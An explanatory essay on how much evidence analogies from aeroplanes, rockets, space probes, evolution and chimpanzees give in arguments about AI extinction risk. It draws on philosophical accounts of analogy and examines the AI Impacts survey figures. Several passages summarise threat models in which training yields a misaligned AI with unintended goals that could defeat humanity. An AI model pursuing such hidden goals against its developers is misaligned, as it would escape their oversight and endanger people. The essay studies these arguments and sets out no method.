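# Analogies from flight, rocketry and biology in arguments about AI risk, and how much evidence they provide

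## Arguments by analogy and their place in debates about AI risk

People argue by analogy when they conclude that two things known to be alike in some ways probably, or at least plausibly, share a further feature that one of them is known to have. Scientists, judges and engineers all reason this way, as do people on both sides of the debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous enough to kill or disempower humanity. There is no record of past AI takeovers, so both sides use cases that do have a record, such as birds and aeroplanes, rockets, space probes, human evolution and the fate of chimpanzees.

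### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses *source* for the case that an argument by analogy starts from and *target* for the case that it draws a conclusion about. The premises are that the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target also has that feature, or a similar one. True premises give this conclusion some support but don't make it certain, and the amount of support varies enormously between arguments.

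One strong argument by analogy comes from pharmacology. In 1934, Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had much less evidence when he argued in 1785 for life on other planets. He noted that the planets orbit the sun as Earth does, that they turn on their axes, and that several have moons, and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them.

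The philosopher Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, set out arguments of this kind in a table with one column for each case. Here is Reid's, with Mars as the target:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

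Hesse called the similarities between the two cases, shown across each row, horizontal relations. Vertical relations are the connections between features of a single case, shown down each column, such as any connection between having a moon and supporting life. Reid's rows match well, but he had no explanation of why a planet with a moon or a daily rotation should also have life, and Hesse's conditions for a good analogy mostly concern that vertical connection.

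Three more terms, which come largely from the economist John Maynard Keynes, help in analysing such arguments. The known similarities make up the *positive analogy*. The known differences, such as Mars being smaller than Earth and further from the sun, make up the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features that the source is known to have but that the target may or may not have. Earth has oceans, for example, and nobody in 1785 knew whether Mars had any. The feature in dispute, here life, always starts in the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to infer.

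### Training, alignment and a book about both

In the AI debate, the target of the analogy is an AI system produced by training. Programmers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a repetitive mathematical structure called a neural network, rather than writing out a chatbot's behaviour line by line. They then train the network by running a fairly simple procedure that adjusts the weights, over trillions of words of text, until it performs well. Nobody can read the trained weights and see what behaviour they encode, as Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a *misaligned* system pursues others. The worry is that developers, who can observe a system's behaviour but cannot read its goals from its weights, may one day train a system that is misaligned and more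 capable than they are.

Several of the best-known analogies appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They define superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for an international treaty to stop attempts to build one. In his review of the book, Kraus considers this thesis unproven. He thinks it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what happens in the years before such a system exists. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares settle none of these questions.

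### Illustrating, showing possible, showing probable

People put analogies to quite different uses, and an analogy that succeeds at one may be worthless at another.

Some analogies only illustrate a position. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Soares opened a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by asking his audience to suppose that mad scientists were breeding extremely intelligent "razor crabs" to control factories and weapons. He said that you might laugh at first, but should worry a little once the scientists show progress. Razor crabs make his position easy to grasp, but they are imaginary and so can't be evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare a war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison conveys how lopsided they expect the fight to be, but gives a reader who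 doubts this no reason to change her mind.

Other analogies aim to show that something is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets all once seemed unattainable, though physics permitted them, and ask why superintelligence should be different. These cases provide some evidence, because a single aeroplane refutes the claim that what looks unattainable never gets built. But they don't show that physics permits any particular machine, since perpetual motion machines also look unattainable and physics does rule them out.

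Showing that something is *probable* takes much more. The book's arguments from evolution and from space probes are meant to show this, since they are used to predict what will happen if companies carry on as they are. Such an argument needs some reason to think that whatever produced the outcome in the source is also present in the target, and some assurance that nobody picked the source because its outcome supported the conclusion. Kraus gives an example of how inconclusive the exchange becomes without these. Yudkowsky and Soares list respects in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves. Kraus says one might reply that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, whereas the ancestors of superintelligence have so far been comparatively harmless chat assistants. Both observations are fair, but they do little to establish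 a probability.

Philosophers call a claim *prima facie plausible* when there are sufficient grounds to investigate it further. This status falls between possible and probable, and no particular probability is attached to it. On one reading, Darwin thought of his comparison between the breeding of domestic animals and selection in nature in roughly this way. He wrote to a colleague in 1860 that it made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then asked how many facts the hypothesis could explain. John Stuart Mill gave analogies more weight, holding that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion. Much of the disagreement over AI analogies arises because one person offers an analogy as a reason to investigate and another takes it as a forecast.

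### Would you board this plane?

The most popular comparison of recent years shows how easily these uses can be mixed. In March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked readers of their *New York Times* essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They then reported that over 700 researchers had answered a 2022 survey about AI, and that half had given a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The presenter Lester Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!" when Raskin put the comparison to him in the NBC interview *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*.

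Writers were still using the plane-crash analogy in 2026. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) expressed expert forecasts as the equivalent of five Dreamliner crashes a day. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, published that November by the blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant!, linked its title question to the 10% to 20% estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer.

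Almost nobody would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of dying, and people use this comparison to suggest that we should feel the same about AI. Asking for that consistency is reasonable, but the comparison is not evidence for the 10% figure. That figure comes from a survey, and its credibility depends on who answered and what they were asked.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 responded, some only in part, a rate of 17%. So the respondents were authors of research papers, and not specifically, as the essay had it, the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in several wordings and assigned some of them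 at random to only part of the sample. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers alongside those from a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023:

| Outcome in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effect, assuming machines come to outdo people at every task | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
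| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second outcome, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In the 2022 survey, only the question about control had a median of 10%, and 162 people answered it, not 700. The essay also left out the part about control and referred to extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems", which is closer to the question with a median of 5%. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a Center for Humane Technology talk by Harris and Raskin with 3.6 million views by the Center's count, kept the part about control but left out disempowerment, saying that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance that humans "will go extinct". Holt himself summarized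 the result accurately on NBC, saying that nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives the 48% figure with the correct wording.

These errors matter less than they seem to. The median estimate for extinction through losing control of AI was double the median for extinction from AI overall, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more probable. The 2023 figures suggest this is because people answer in round numbers, so when the share who say 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. "Somewhere between two fifths and a half" is a fair summary of that share across all the questions, and the essay was not far off.

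The sample also does not look badly skewed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions, and worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method answers the second point fairly well, mainly with evidence from the 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, which asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries them most. Only 3% prioritized existential risk. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

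More seriously, the respondents may not be in a position to know. An aircraft engineer who gave a 10% chance of a crash would base it on test results and the failure records of other aircraft. AI researchers have nothing comparable for human extinction, and AI Impacts itself calls their predictions inconsistent and unreliable, though it adds, rightly, that they refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked in a different way and got different numbers for extinction from AI by 2100, with a median of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at prediction). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same complaint about individual estimates. Her example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate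 breaks containment* (2026) put the odds above 10% within a decade.

Few people would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, or even a 0.38% chance, which is about one crash in 260 flights. Because most people would refuse to board at any of the disputed estimates of AI risk, the comparison is a good way to convey that even the low estimates are alarming, but an audience's refusal is no evidence of which estimate is right.

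### Analogies that are meant to carry the argument

Other analogies are meant to support a conclusion about AI directly, without a survey. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and some people infer that a machine could match the brain without copying it. Some alignment researchers believe that powerful AI needs a theory before anyone builds it, just as a Moon rocket needed a theory of its flight. Aircraft became safe because engineers learned from crashes, and some people expect AI to become safer in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare AI to a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch, when it is out of reach. They also argue that evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce but produced people who crave ice cream, and that training may likewise produce goals its developers never intended. Humans dominate chimpanzees because they are more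 intelligent, and some people worry that a more intelligent machine might dominate humans. Some forecasters distrust single cases and prefer to count outcomes across a whole class of them.

Reassuring analogies, such as comparisons of AI to a toaster or Google Maps, can be as loose as alarming ones. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra objected to the Google Maps comparison because a person wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, and neural networks aren't made that way. Matthew Barnett, who quotes her in *Against most AI risk analogies*, agrees that the analogy is bad but questions whether the chimpanzee analogy is much better.

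## Criteria for a good analogical argument

To decide whether the chimpanzee analogy is better than the Google Maps one, we need a standard that applies to both. Nobody has found a mechanical test for good arguments by analogy like the ones logic provides for valid deductions. But philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several standards, and we can learn what to ask of an analogy from their disagreements.

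### Why counting similarities fails

The simplest standard is the number of properties the source and target share. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of the ten properties we have compared, the probability that they agree in the next one is 0.9. He applied this only where we know a great deal about both things, which is why he dismissed Reid's argument for life on other planets.

One problem with counting similarities is that properties have no natural unit. Reid noted that the planets orbit the sun and are lit by it, which could count as one similarity or two. A worse problem is that some similarities provide no support at all. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave the example that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among line segments. Both relations hold between a thing and itself, hold in both directions,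 and hold between A and C if they hold between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that line segments of the same length do too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a rule that counts every similarity as evidence would wrongly give this conclusion some support.

An example from Davies and Russell (1987), *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, suggests that a better measure of similarity would not solve the problem. Suppose you examine one robin and find that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. You would expect the next robin to have legs longer than its beak, but you wouldn't expect its beak to have a scratch. The two birds are equally similar in both inferences, so similarity can't explain why the first is so much stronger. It is stronger because being a robin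 has a lot to do with a bird's proportions and nothing to do with its scratches.

### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse's conditions for a good scientific analogy take account of such connections:

1. The source and target must share observable similarities, of a kind people could notice without a theory of either. Echoes and reflections are an example, since people saw the likeness long before they understood sound or light.
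2. Within the source, the known similarities must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries over. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation holds in the target.
3. The known differences must not include any essential property or causal relation of the source.

The history of heat illustrates the third condition. Physicists once modelled heat on a fluid because it flows from hotter places to colder ones. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and this is central to the theory of fluids. By the mid-nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat and work can turn into each other, so the total amount of heat can change. In Hesse's view, this made the analogy unacceptable.

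All three conditions are too strict. The first excludes analogies between systems that share only the form of their equations, and some of these analogies have been very successful. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravity inside itself. He correctly suggested that electrical force, like gravity, therefore weakens with the square of distance. The second condition excludes mathematics, which involves no causal relations, and arguments from a strong correlation whose cause is unknown.

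The trouble with the third condition is that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. If you are inferring from fish how a whale breathes, its lungs matter a great deal, but if you are inferring how its shape helps it swim, they hardly matter. Still, Hesse's second and third conditions explain how an argument can cite many true similarities and provide no support for its conclusion, which counting similarities cannot explain.

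### Shared systems of relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a different standard in 1983. According to her *structure-mapping* theory, a good analogy matches the relations between things rather than the features of each thing alone. Water in a pipe and electricity in a wire look nothing alike. But a difference in pressure between the ends of the pipe drives the water, and a difference in voltage between the ends of the wire drives the current. The equations match as well:

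- pressure difference = flow × a constant for the pipe
- voltage difference = current × resistance of the wire

Gentner calls an analogy *systematic* if it matches networks of relations, joined by higher-order relations such as "causes", rather than isolated facts. In the original theory, more systematic analogies support more plausible inferences.

A comparison between Antarctica and Mars shows a flaw in structure-mapping. In 1993 the scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. Antarctica therefore matches present-day Mars more systematically than it matches ancient Mars, so structure-mapping implies that the lakes are better evidence for life there now than for life there in the past. But the microbes survive in spite of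 the cold, so a warmer Mars would have been more likely to support similar life. Structure-mapping counts the shared cold in the analogy's favour because it ignores whether a factor helps or hinders life.

The example is evidence against systematicity as a standard of plausibility, but not against it as a description of how people think. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes systematicity as a preference people show when comparing two cases. She treats the resulting inferences as candidates that people must check against what they know about the target.

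She also reviews evidence about which cases come to mind. In 2015, Trench and Minervino asked participants to come up with a persuasive analogy for a scenario that paralleled part of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Surface resemblance and deeper resemblance often go together in ordinary life, so relying on surface resemblance usually does little harm, but an analogy that comes to mind easily may still be a poor one.

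### The articulation model

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on analogy, looks first at the connection within the source and only then at similarity. His *articulation model* (2010) has two requirements. The first is a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. This connection is often causal, but it can also be a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. The second is that there must be no *critical disanalogy*, a known difference that removes something the prior association depends on.

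To apply the model, you state the prior association explicitly and list the factors that are essential to it. You then look for each factor in the target. The argument passes if you know that at least one factor is present and don't know that any is absent.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, works through an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association here is the proof for rectangles:

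- If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* = *c* for some constant *c*.
- The area is therefore *x*(*c* − *x*).
- The slope of this function is *c* − 2*x*, which is zero when *x* = *c*/2. Then *y* = *c*/2 as well, and the rectangle is a square.

The proof depends on a formula for area, a fixed sum of the sides and a method for finding the maximum of a function. Boxes have a counterpart to each. The edges satisfy *x* + *y* + *z* = *c*, the volume is *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*), and calculus provides a similar method for functions of two variables. The guess is therefore worth pursuing, and it turns out to be correct.

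Bartha claims only that an argument that passes makes its conclusion prima facie plausible. He acknowledges in the encyclopedia that the model may be too permissive. One known match is enough, and ignorance of the other factors doesn't count against the argument, so someone who knows very little about the target will find very few critical disanalogies. This is a particular concern with superintelligence, because nobody has built one and little is known about it. Analogies about it can pass the test easily, so passing provides little evidence for their conclusions.

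### Norton's material theory

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that the search for general criteria is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that every set of criteria runs into counterexamples, which lead philosophers to add further conditions endlessly. Requiring a causal connection, for example, would not have stopped nineteenth-century physicists from inferring that light waves travel through a medium, which they called the ether. They knew that sound waves and water waves travel through a medium, and that how these waves move depends on it. Physicists largely abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

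According to Norton, a particular fact that covers both the source and the target always justifies an argument by analogy. He calls this the *fact of analogy*. We should judge the argument's strength by investigating that fact rather than by refining our general principles.

His main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon in 1610. Galileo watched through his telescope as the boundary between the dark and sunlit parts of the Moon advanced. Bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of it, grew, and eventually joined the sunlit part. He noted that the same thing happens on Earth at sunrise, when light reaches the mountain peaks before the plains.

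The fact of analogy here is that the dark patterns on the Moon, like those on Earth, are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the rest is geometry. A ray that grazes the surface at the boundary and then strikes a peak forms one side of a right-angled triangle, whose corners are the boundary, the peak and the Moon's centre. If *R* is the Moon's radius and *d* is the distance from the boundary to the peak, the height of the mountain is

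√(*R*² + *d*²) − *R*.

Galileo saw some peaks light up at more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the boundary. Setting *d* to a twentieth of the diameter, or *R*/10, gives a height of about *R*/200, roughly five miles. Galileo put the highest mountain at four miles, which Norton says compares well with modern estimates.

Norton points out that this argument hardly depends on the Earth. Galileo could instead have pointed to a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. The argument depends on the patterns on the Moon being shadows, and the evidence for this was that they moved as shadows do. The Moon also has large dark areas that look like seas but contain no water. The overall resemblance between the Earth and the Moon was the same for the inference to seas as for the inference to mountains, but only the inference to mountains was based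 on a fact.

Bartha agrees that this analysis works for Galileo, but objects that scientists are often trying to discover whether two things are analogous in the first place. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney suggested that the distinct frequencies of light given off by hydrogen arise from vibrations, like the harmonics of a violin string. He and others expected to find whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like strings, because that was the hypothesis they hoped to test. Similarly, in the geometrical example, people can see that the analogy between rectangles and boxes is promising long before they know a theorem that covers both.

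Archaeologists face the same difficulty when they interpret European cave art, some of it over 20,000 years old, by comparing it with similar images made by the San people of southern Africa, who use them to represent religious ideas and hallucinations. The generalization that people use such images this way is far too broad, and it is hard to find a narrower one that still supports the conclusion. Bartha thinks Norton's theory would wrongly dismiss respectable arguments of this kind.

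In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) accepts much of this as a description of how scientists work, but says his concern is what justifies a conclusion. He holds that if there is no true fact of analogy, the inference is a fallacy, however promising it looked. Hydrogen's frequencies turned out to come from quantum jumps, so in his view Stoney's inference never had any justification.

Bartha has the better account of what to investigate. Stoney could not have known in 1871 whether his fact of analogy was true, so a test that required him to know this could not have helped him decide whether to investigate it. But Norton is right that an analogy gives us little reason to *believe* its conclusion until we have independent evidence that the same thing is going on in both cases. People who argue about AI from evolution or from rockets are mostly in Stoney's position, because they disagree about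 whether AI resembles these cases in the way that matters.

### When an analogy becomes a deduction

Davies and Russell asked what we would have to know for an argument by analogy to be logically valid. Suppose that Bob and John both own 1982 Mustangs of the same model, with the same engine and in the same condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, then Bob's is worth about the same, but if John's car is red, we can't infer that Bob's is too. This is because we already know that a car's make, model, year, engine and condition determine its value but not its colour.

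Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a *determination rule*. In its simplest form, it says that either everything with property *P* has property *Q*, or nothing with property *P* does. More generally, one set of features *F* determines another feature *G* if any two things that agree on *F* also agree on *G*:

if *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*), then *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*).

If a rule of this form is true, and the source and target agree on *F*, they must also agree on *G*. We still need the source to learn the value of *G*. Even if we know what determines the price of a Mustang, we have to check the price of one. Davies and Russell require this feature, which they call non-redundancy. If we already knew that all such Mustangs cost $3,500, we could apply that directly to Bob's car, and John's would be irrelevant.

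They also describe a computer program that reasons in this way. In their example, it has to work out Jack's native language from facts about two other people: Giuseppe, who is male and six feet tall like Jack, but Italian, and Jill, a woman of a different height who is British like Jack. The program has a rule that nationality determines native language, so it ignores Giuseppe, who is more similar overall, and correctly concludes from Jill that Jack's native language is English.

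We seldom have such rules when we need an analogy. Schaumann did not know every property of meperidine that might affect whether it relieved pain. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory predicts, so they can hardly start with a complete list of what determines those reactions. Even the rule about nationality needs an exception for Switzerland, which has several national languages. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), a later paper by Davies, offers a statistical counterpart to determination called uniformity. But someone still has to show that the relationship holds, and for strict rules this is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

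Determination rules are still useful for identifying what an argument assumes. For instance, someone who infers the behaviour of AI systems from the behaviour of evolved animals must think that some feature the two share largely determines that behaviour. We can then ask which feature that is and how they know it has this effect.

### Franklin and lightning

Benjamin Franklin's 1749 argument about lightning shows how far these standards can conflict. He listed twelve respects in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" that people produced in laboratories. Both give light of the same colour, move swiftly along a crooked path, make a crack, and are conducted by metals. Both can pass through water or ice, split objects, kill animals, melt metal, set things on fire, and leave a smell of sulphur. Pointed objects attract the electrical fluid, and Franklin thought they would probably attract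 lightning too, so he proposed an experiment to find out.

| Standard | Franklin's argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Counting similarities | Twelve similarities and no differences listed | Strong |
| Hesse's conditions | Plenty of observable similarities, but no known causal link between them and attraction by points | Fails |
| Structure-mapping | Mostly separate facts, with no network of relations connecting them to attraction by points | Weak |
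| Articulation model | A strong correlation in the source, and no critical factor known to be absent from lightning | Worth investigating |
| Material theory | Depends on whether lightning really is electrical | Justified, because it is |
| Determination rules | No known rule that the twelve features determine how something responds to points | Not a valid deduction |

The articulation model comes closest to Franklin's own conclusion, since he asked for an experiment. Thomas-François Dalibard confirmed in France in May 1752 that lightning is electrical, according to Invention & Technology. One success does not prove that the argument was good, because bad arguments sometimes have true conclusions. But a standard is probably too strict if it implies that Franklin's experiment was not worth doing.

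Franklin's argument may come closer to meeting Hesse's conditions than the table suggests. The list dates from November 1749, but his *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to John Mitchel dated April 29, 1749* had already proposed a hypothesis that explained thunderstorms by the behaviour of "electric fire". So he probably suspected that a single substance was responsible for all twelve features and for the attraction to points. If so, he did have a causal connection in mind, although he left it out of the list. The similarities then served as evidence that lightning was electrical, which is Norton's fact of analogy. This also explains why the list is persuasive when the one about swans is not. Something other than electricity would be unlikely to match it in all twelve respects, whereas many unrelated relations share the logical properties that Achinstein described.

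Once experiments had shown that lightning is electrical, Franklin no longer needed the list. MacTutor's *Franklin Benjamin* explains that he based the lightning rod on this discovery and on his experiments with grounded and pointed conductors. The laboratory was still useful because he had learned there what pointed conductors do to electricity.

### Four questions to ask of an analogy

No single account handles all of these cases, but together they suggest four questions that anyone can ask of an analogy about AI.

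1. **What feature is carried over?** The same comparison can support one conclusion and not another, as with the robin's legs and its scratch. "AI is like evolution" is too vague to assess until someone says what AI is supposed to have in common with evolution.
2. **What produces that feature in the source?** This is the prior association. If nobody can say what it is, as nobody could say in Reid's day why a planet with a moon should have life, the argument is weak however many similarities it lists. A reliable correlation can stand in for a known cause, but one case is not enough to establish a correlation.
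3. **Is that cause present in the target?** If we know that it is absent, there is a critical disanalogy and the argument fails. If we don't know, the conclusion may deserve investigation. We need positive evidence that the cause is present before the analogy can make the conclusion probable. We should also look for anything in the target that would counteract the cause, as cold counteracts life on Mars.
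4. **If we know that the cause is present, does the source still add anything?** Sometimes it does not, because we could have reached the same conclusion by studying the target alone.

The answer to the third question can undermine the fourth. Suppose that *X* causes *Y* in laboratory animals through an intermediate step *Z*, and we want to know whether *X* also causes *Y* in people. To be sure that the animals are a good guide, we might check that *X* causes *Z* and *Z* causes *Y* in people. But then we would already know that *X* causes *Y* in people, and we wouldn't need the evidence from animals. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) discusses this problem, which philosophers call the *extrapolator's circle*.

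The philosopher Daniel Steel's proposed solution is to compare the source and target only at key stages of the process. His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in several animal species, though its effects vary greatly with the animal's metabolism. People exposed to it had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, so the human data could not show whether aflatoxin was a cause. Steel's method is to work out the mechanism in animals and then check whether people share the stages closest to the outcome, through which any effect would have to pass. The animal studies are still useful because they supply the parts of the mechanism that nobody has traced in people.

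Khosrowi thinks this works better for explaining past effects than for predicting future ones. With aflatoxin, the exposure and the cancers had already occurred, and researchers only had to find out whether one caused the other. When nobody has yet observed the cause or effect in the target, the statistical data that economists prefer cannot show whether the two cases are similar enough, and he suggests that economists may also need qualitative evidence. Predictions about superintelligence face the same difficulty, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence or its effects.

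## Evidential weight and the selection of cases

An analogy can have satisfactory answers to all four questions and still leave a reader unsure how much it should change her mind. That depends on how much more likely the facts about the source would be if the claim about AI were true than if it were false, and on how the person offering the analogy chose it.

### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

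odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose you think a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes the odds to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. Someone who started at 1% would move only to about 2%. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Irrelevant similarities, like the scratch on the robin's beak, have a ratio of 1. For instance, artificial neural networks resemble brains in having many simple, connected units, but they have these units whether or not they turn out to be dangerous.

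### Why there is often nothing new to learn

Bayes' rule applies when you learn something, but most people who hear AI compared to aeroplanes or chimpanzees already know the relevant facts. Those facts have already had whatever effect they will have on those people's probabilities. If your background knowledge *K* already includes the evidence *E*, then the probability of a hypothesis *H* given *E* and *K* equals its probability given *K*. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that it is hard to express everything an analogy contains in one proposition, and that a brand new hypothesis may have no earlier probability to revise.

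The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that any rule for raising your probability without new evidence, even slightly and in response to a good analogy, exposes you to a guaranteed loss. In a simplified version of the problem, a ticket pays $100 if some claim is true. You give the claim a 20% chance today, but your rule will have you raise this to 30% tomorrow whatever happens. You would consider it fair to sell the ticket for $20 today and buy it back for $30 tomorrow, which would lose you $10 whether or not the claim is true.

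Philosophers have responded in three main ways. Wesley Salmon and others suggested that analogies help to set a hypothesis's probability before anyone tests it. A new hypothesis needs a high enough initial probability for later observations to make it credible, and an analogy can justify giving it one. This fits Franklin's list of similarities between lightning and electricity, which he made before the experiment. But it works only for new hypotheses, and people who have argued about AI for years already assign probabilities to most of the disputed claims.

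Others allow people to revise their probabilities informally. Someone may have known for decades how aircraft became safe without ever considering whether this bears on AI. She learns of the connection from the analogy, and it seems reasonable for her to change her mind. Archaeologists often reinterpret old finds in this way. Van Fraassen's objection doesn't apply, because nobody can exploit a change of mind that follows no rule. But there is also no rule for how large the change should be.

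In *Confirmation by analogy* (2022), Francesco Nappo is more optimistic about ordinary analogies. He offers a way to represent them in Bayesian terms and finds that the analogies that can confirm a hypothesis are largely those that meet Hesse's conditions.

Likelihood ratios are still useful for checking informal changes in belief. You can imagine that you don't yet know how the source case turned out, and ask how much more you would expect the actual outcome if the claim about AI were true than if it were false. If you would expect it hardly any more, the analogy should barely change your view, however apt it seems.

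### Black holes in the laboratory

The remaining response is to get new evidence by experimenting on the source. Physicists have tried this to learn about black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off a faint glow, now called Hawking radiation. Nobody has detected it, because the glow of any known black hole would be far too weak to pick out against the background radiation that fills space. The calculation is also in doubt, because the radiation's wavelength, traced back to the edge of the black hole, becomes so short that physicists expect the theories Hawking used to break down.

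In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying a fluid instead. If water runs down a bath's drain faster than sound travels through it, sound from a loudspeaker under the drain can't get back up, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Physicists call such a system a *dumb hole*, in the sense of mute. The equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as those for light near a black hole, and Unruh showed that they predict a similar radiation made of sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting it in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a form of matter made by cooling a gas to extremely low temperatures.

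Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that results like this could confirm that real black holes radiate. Their argument relies on *universality*, meaning that a phenomenon does not depend on the small-scale details of the system. The equations for a fluid also break down at short distances, because fluids consist of atoms. If very different fluids all produce the radiation anyway, the physics at short distances may not matter for black holes either.

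Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues later put this in Bayesian form in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). They suppose that a single background assumption makes both the fluid model and the black hole model more likely to be accurate. An experiment on the fluid then raises the probability of the assumption, which raises the probability that black holes radiate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being true. Black holes radiate with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, which gives a 60% chance that they radiate. Each fluid produces radiation with probability 0.9 if the assumption is true and 0.3 if it is false. One successful experiment then raises the probability for black holes to 70%, a second kind of fluid raises it to 76%, and a third to 79%. More experiments can never raise it above 80%, because they can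 only show that the shared assumption is true, and even then there is a 20% chance that black holes don't radiate. Dardashti and colleagues prove that their model has this kind of limit in general, and they call it saturation. They also prove that we learn more from fluids whose basic physics we understand less well. If we were already sure that a fluid would produce radiation, we would learn little from seeing it happen.

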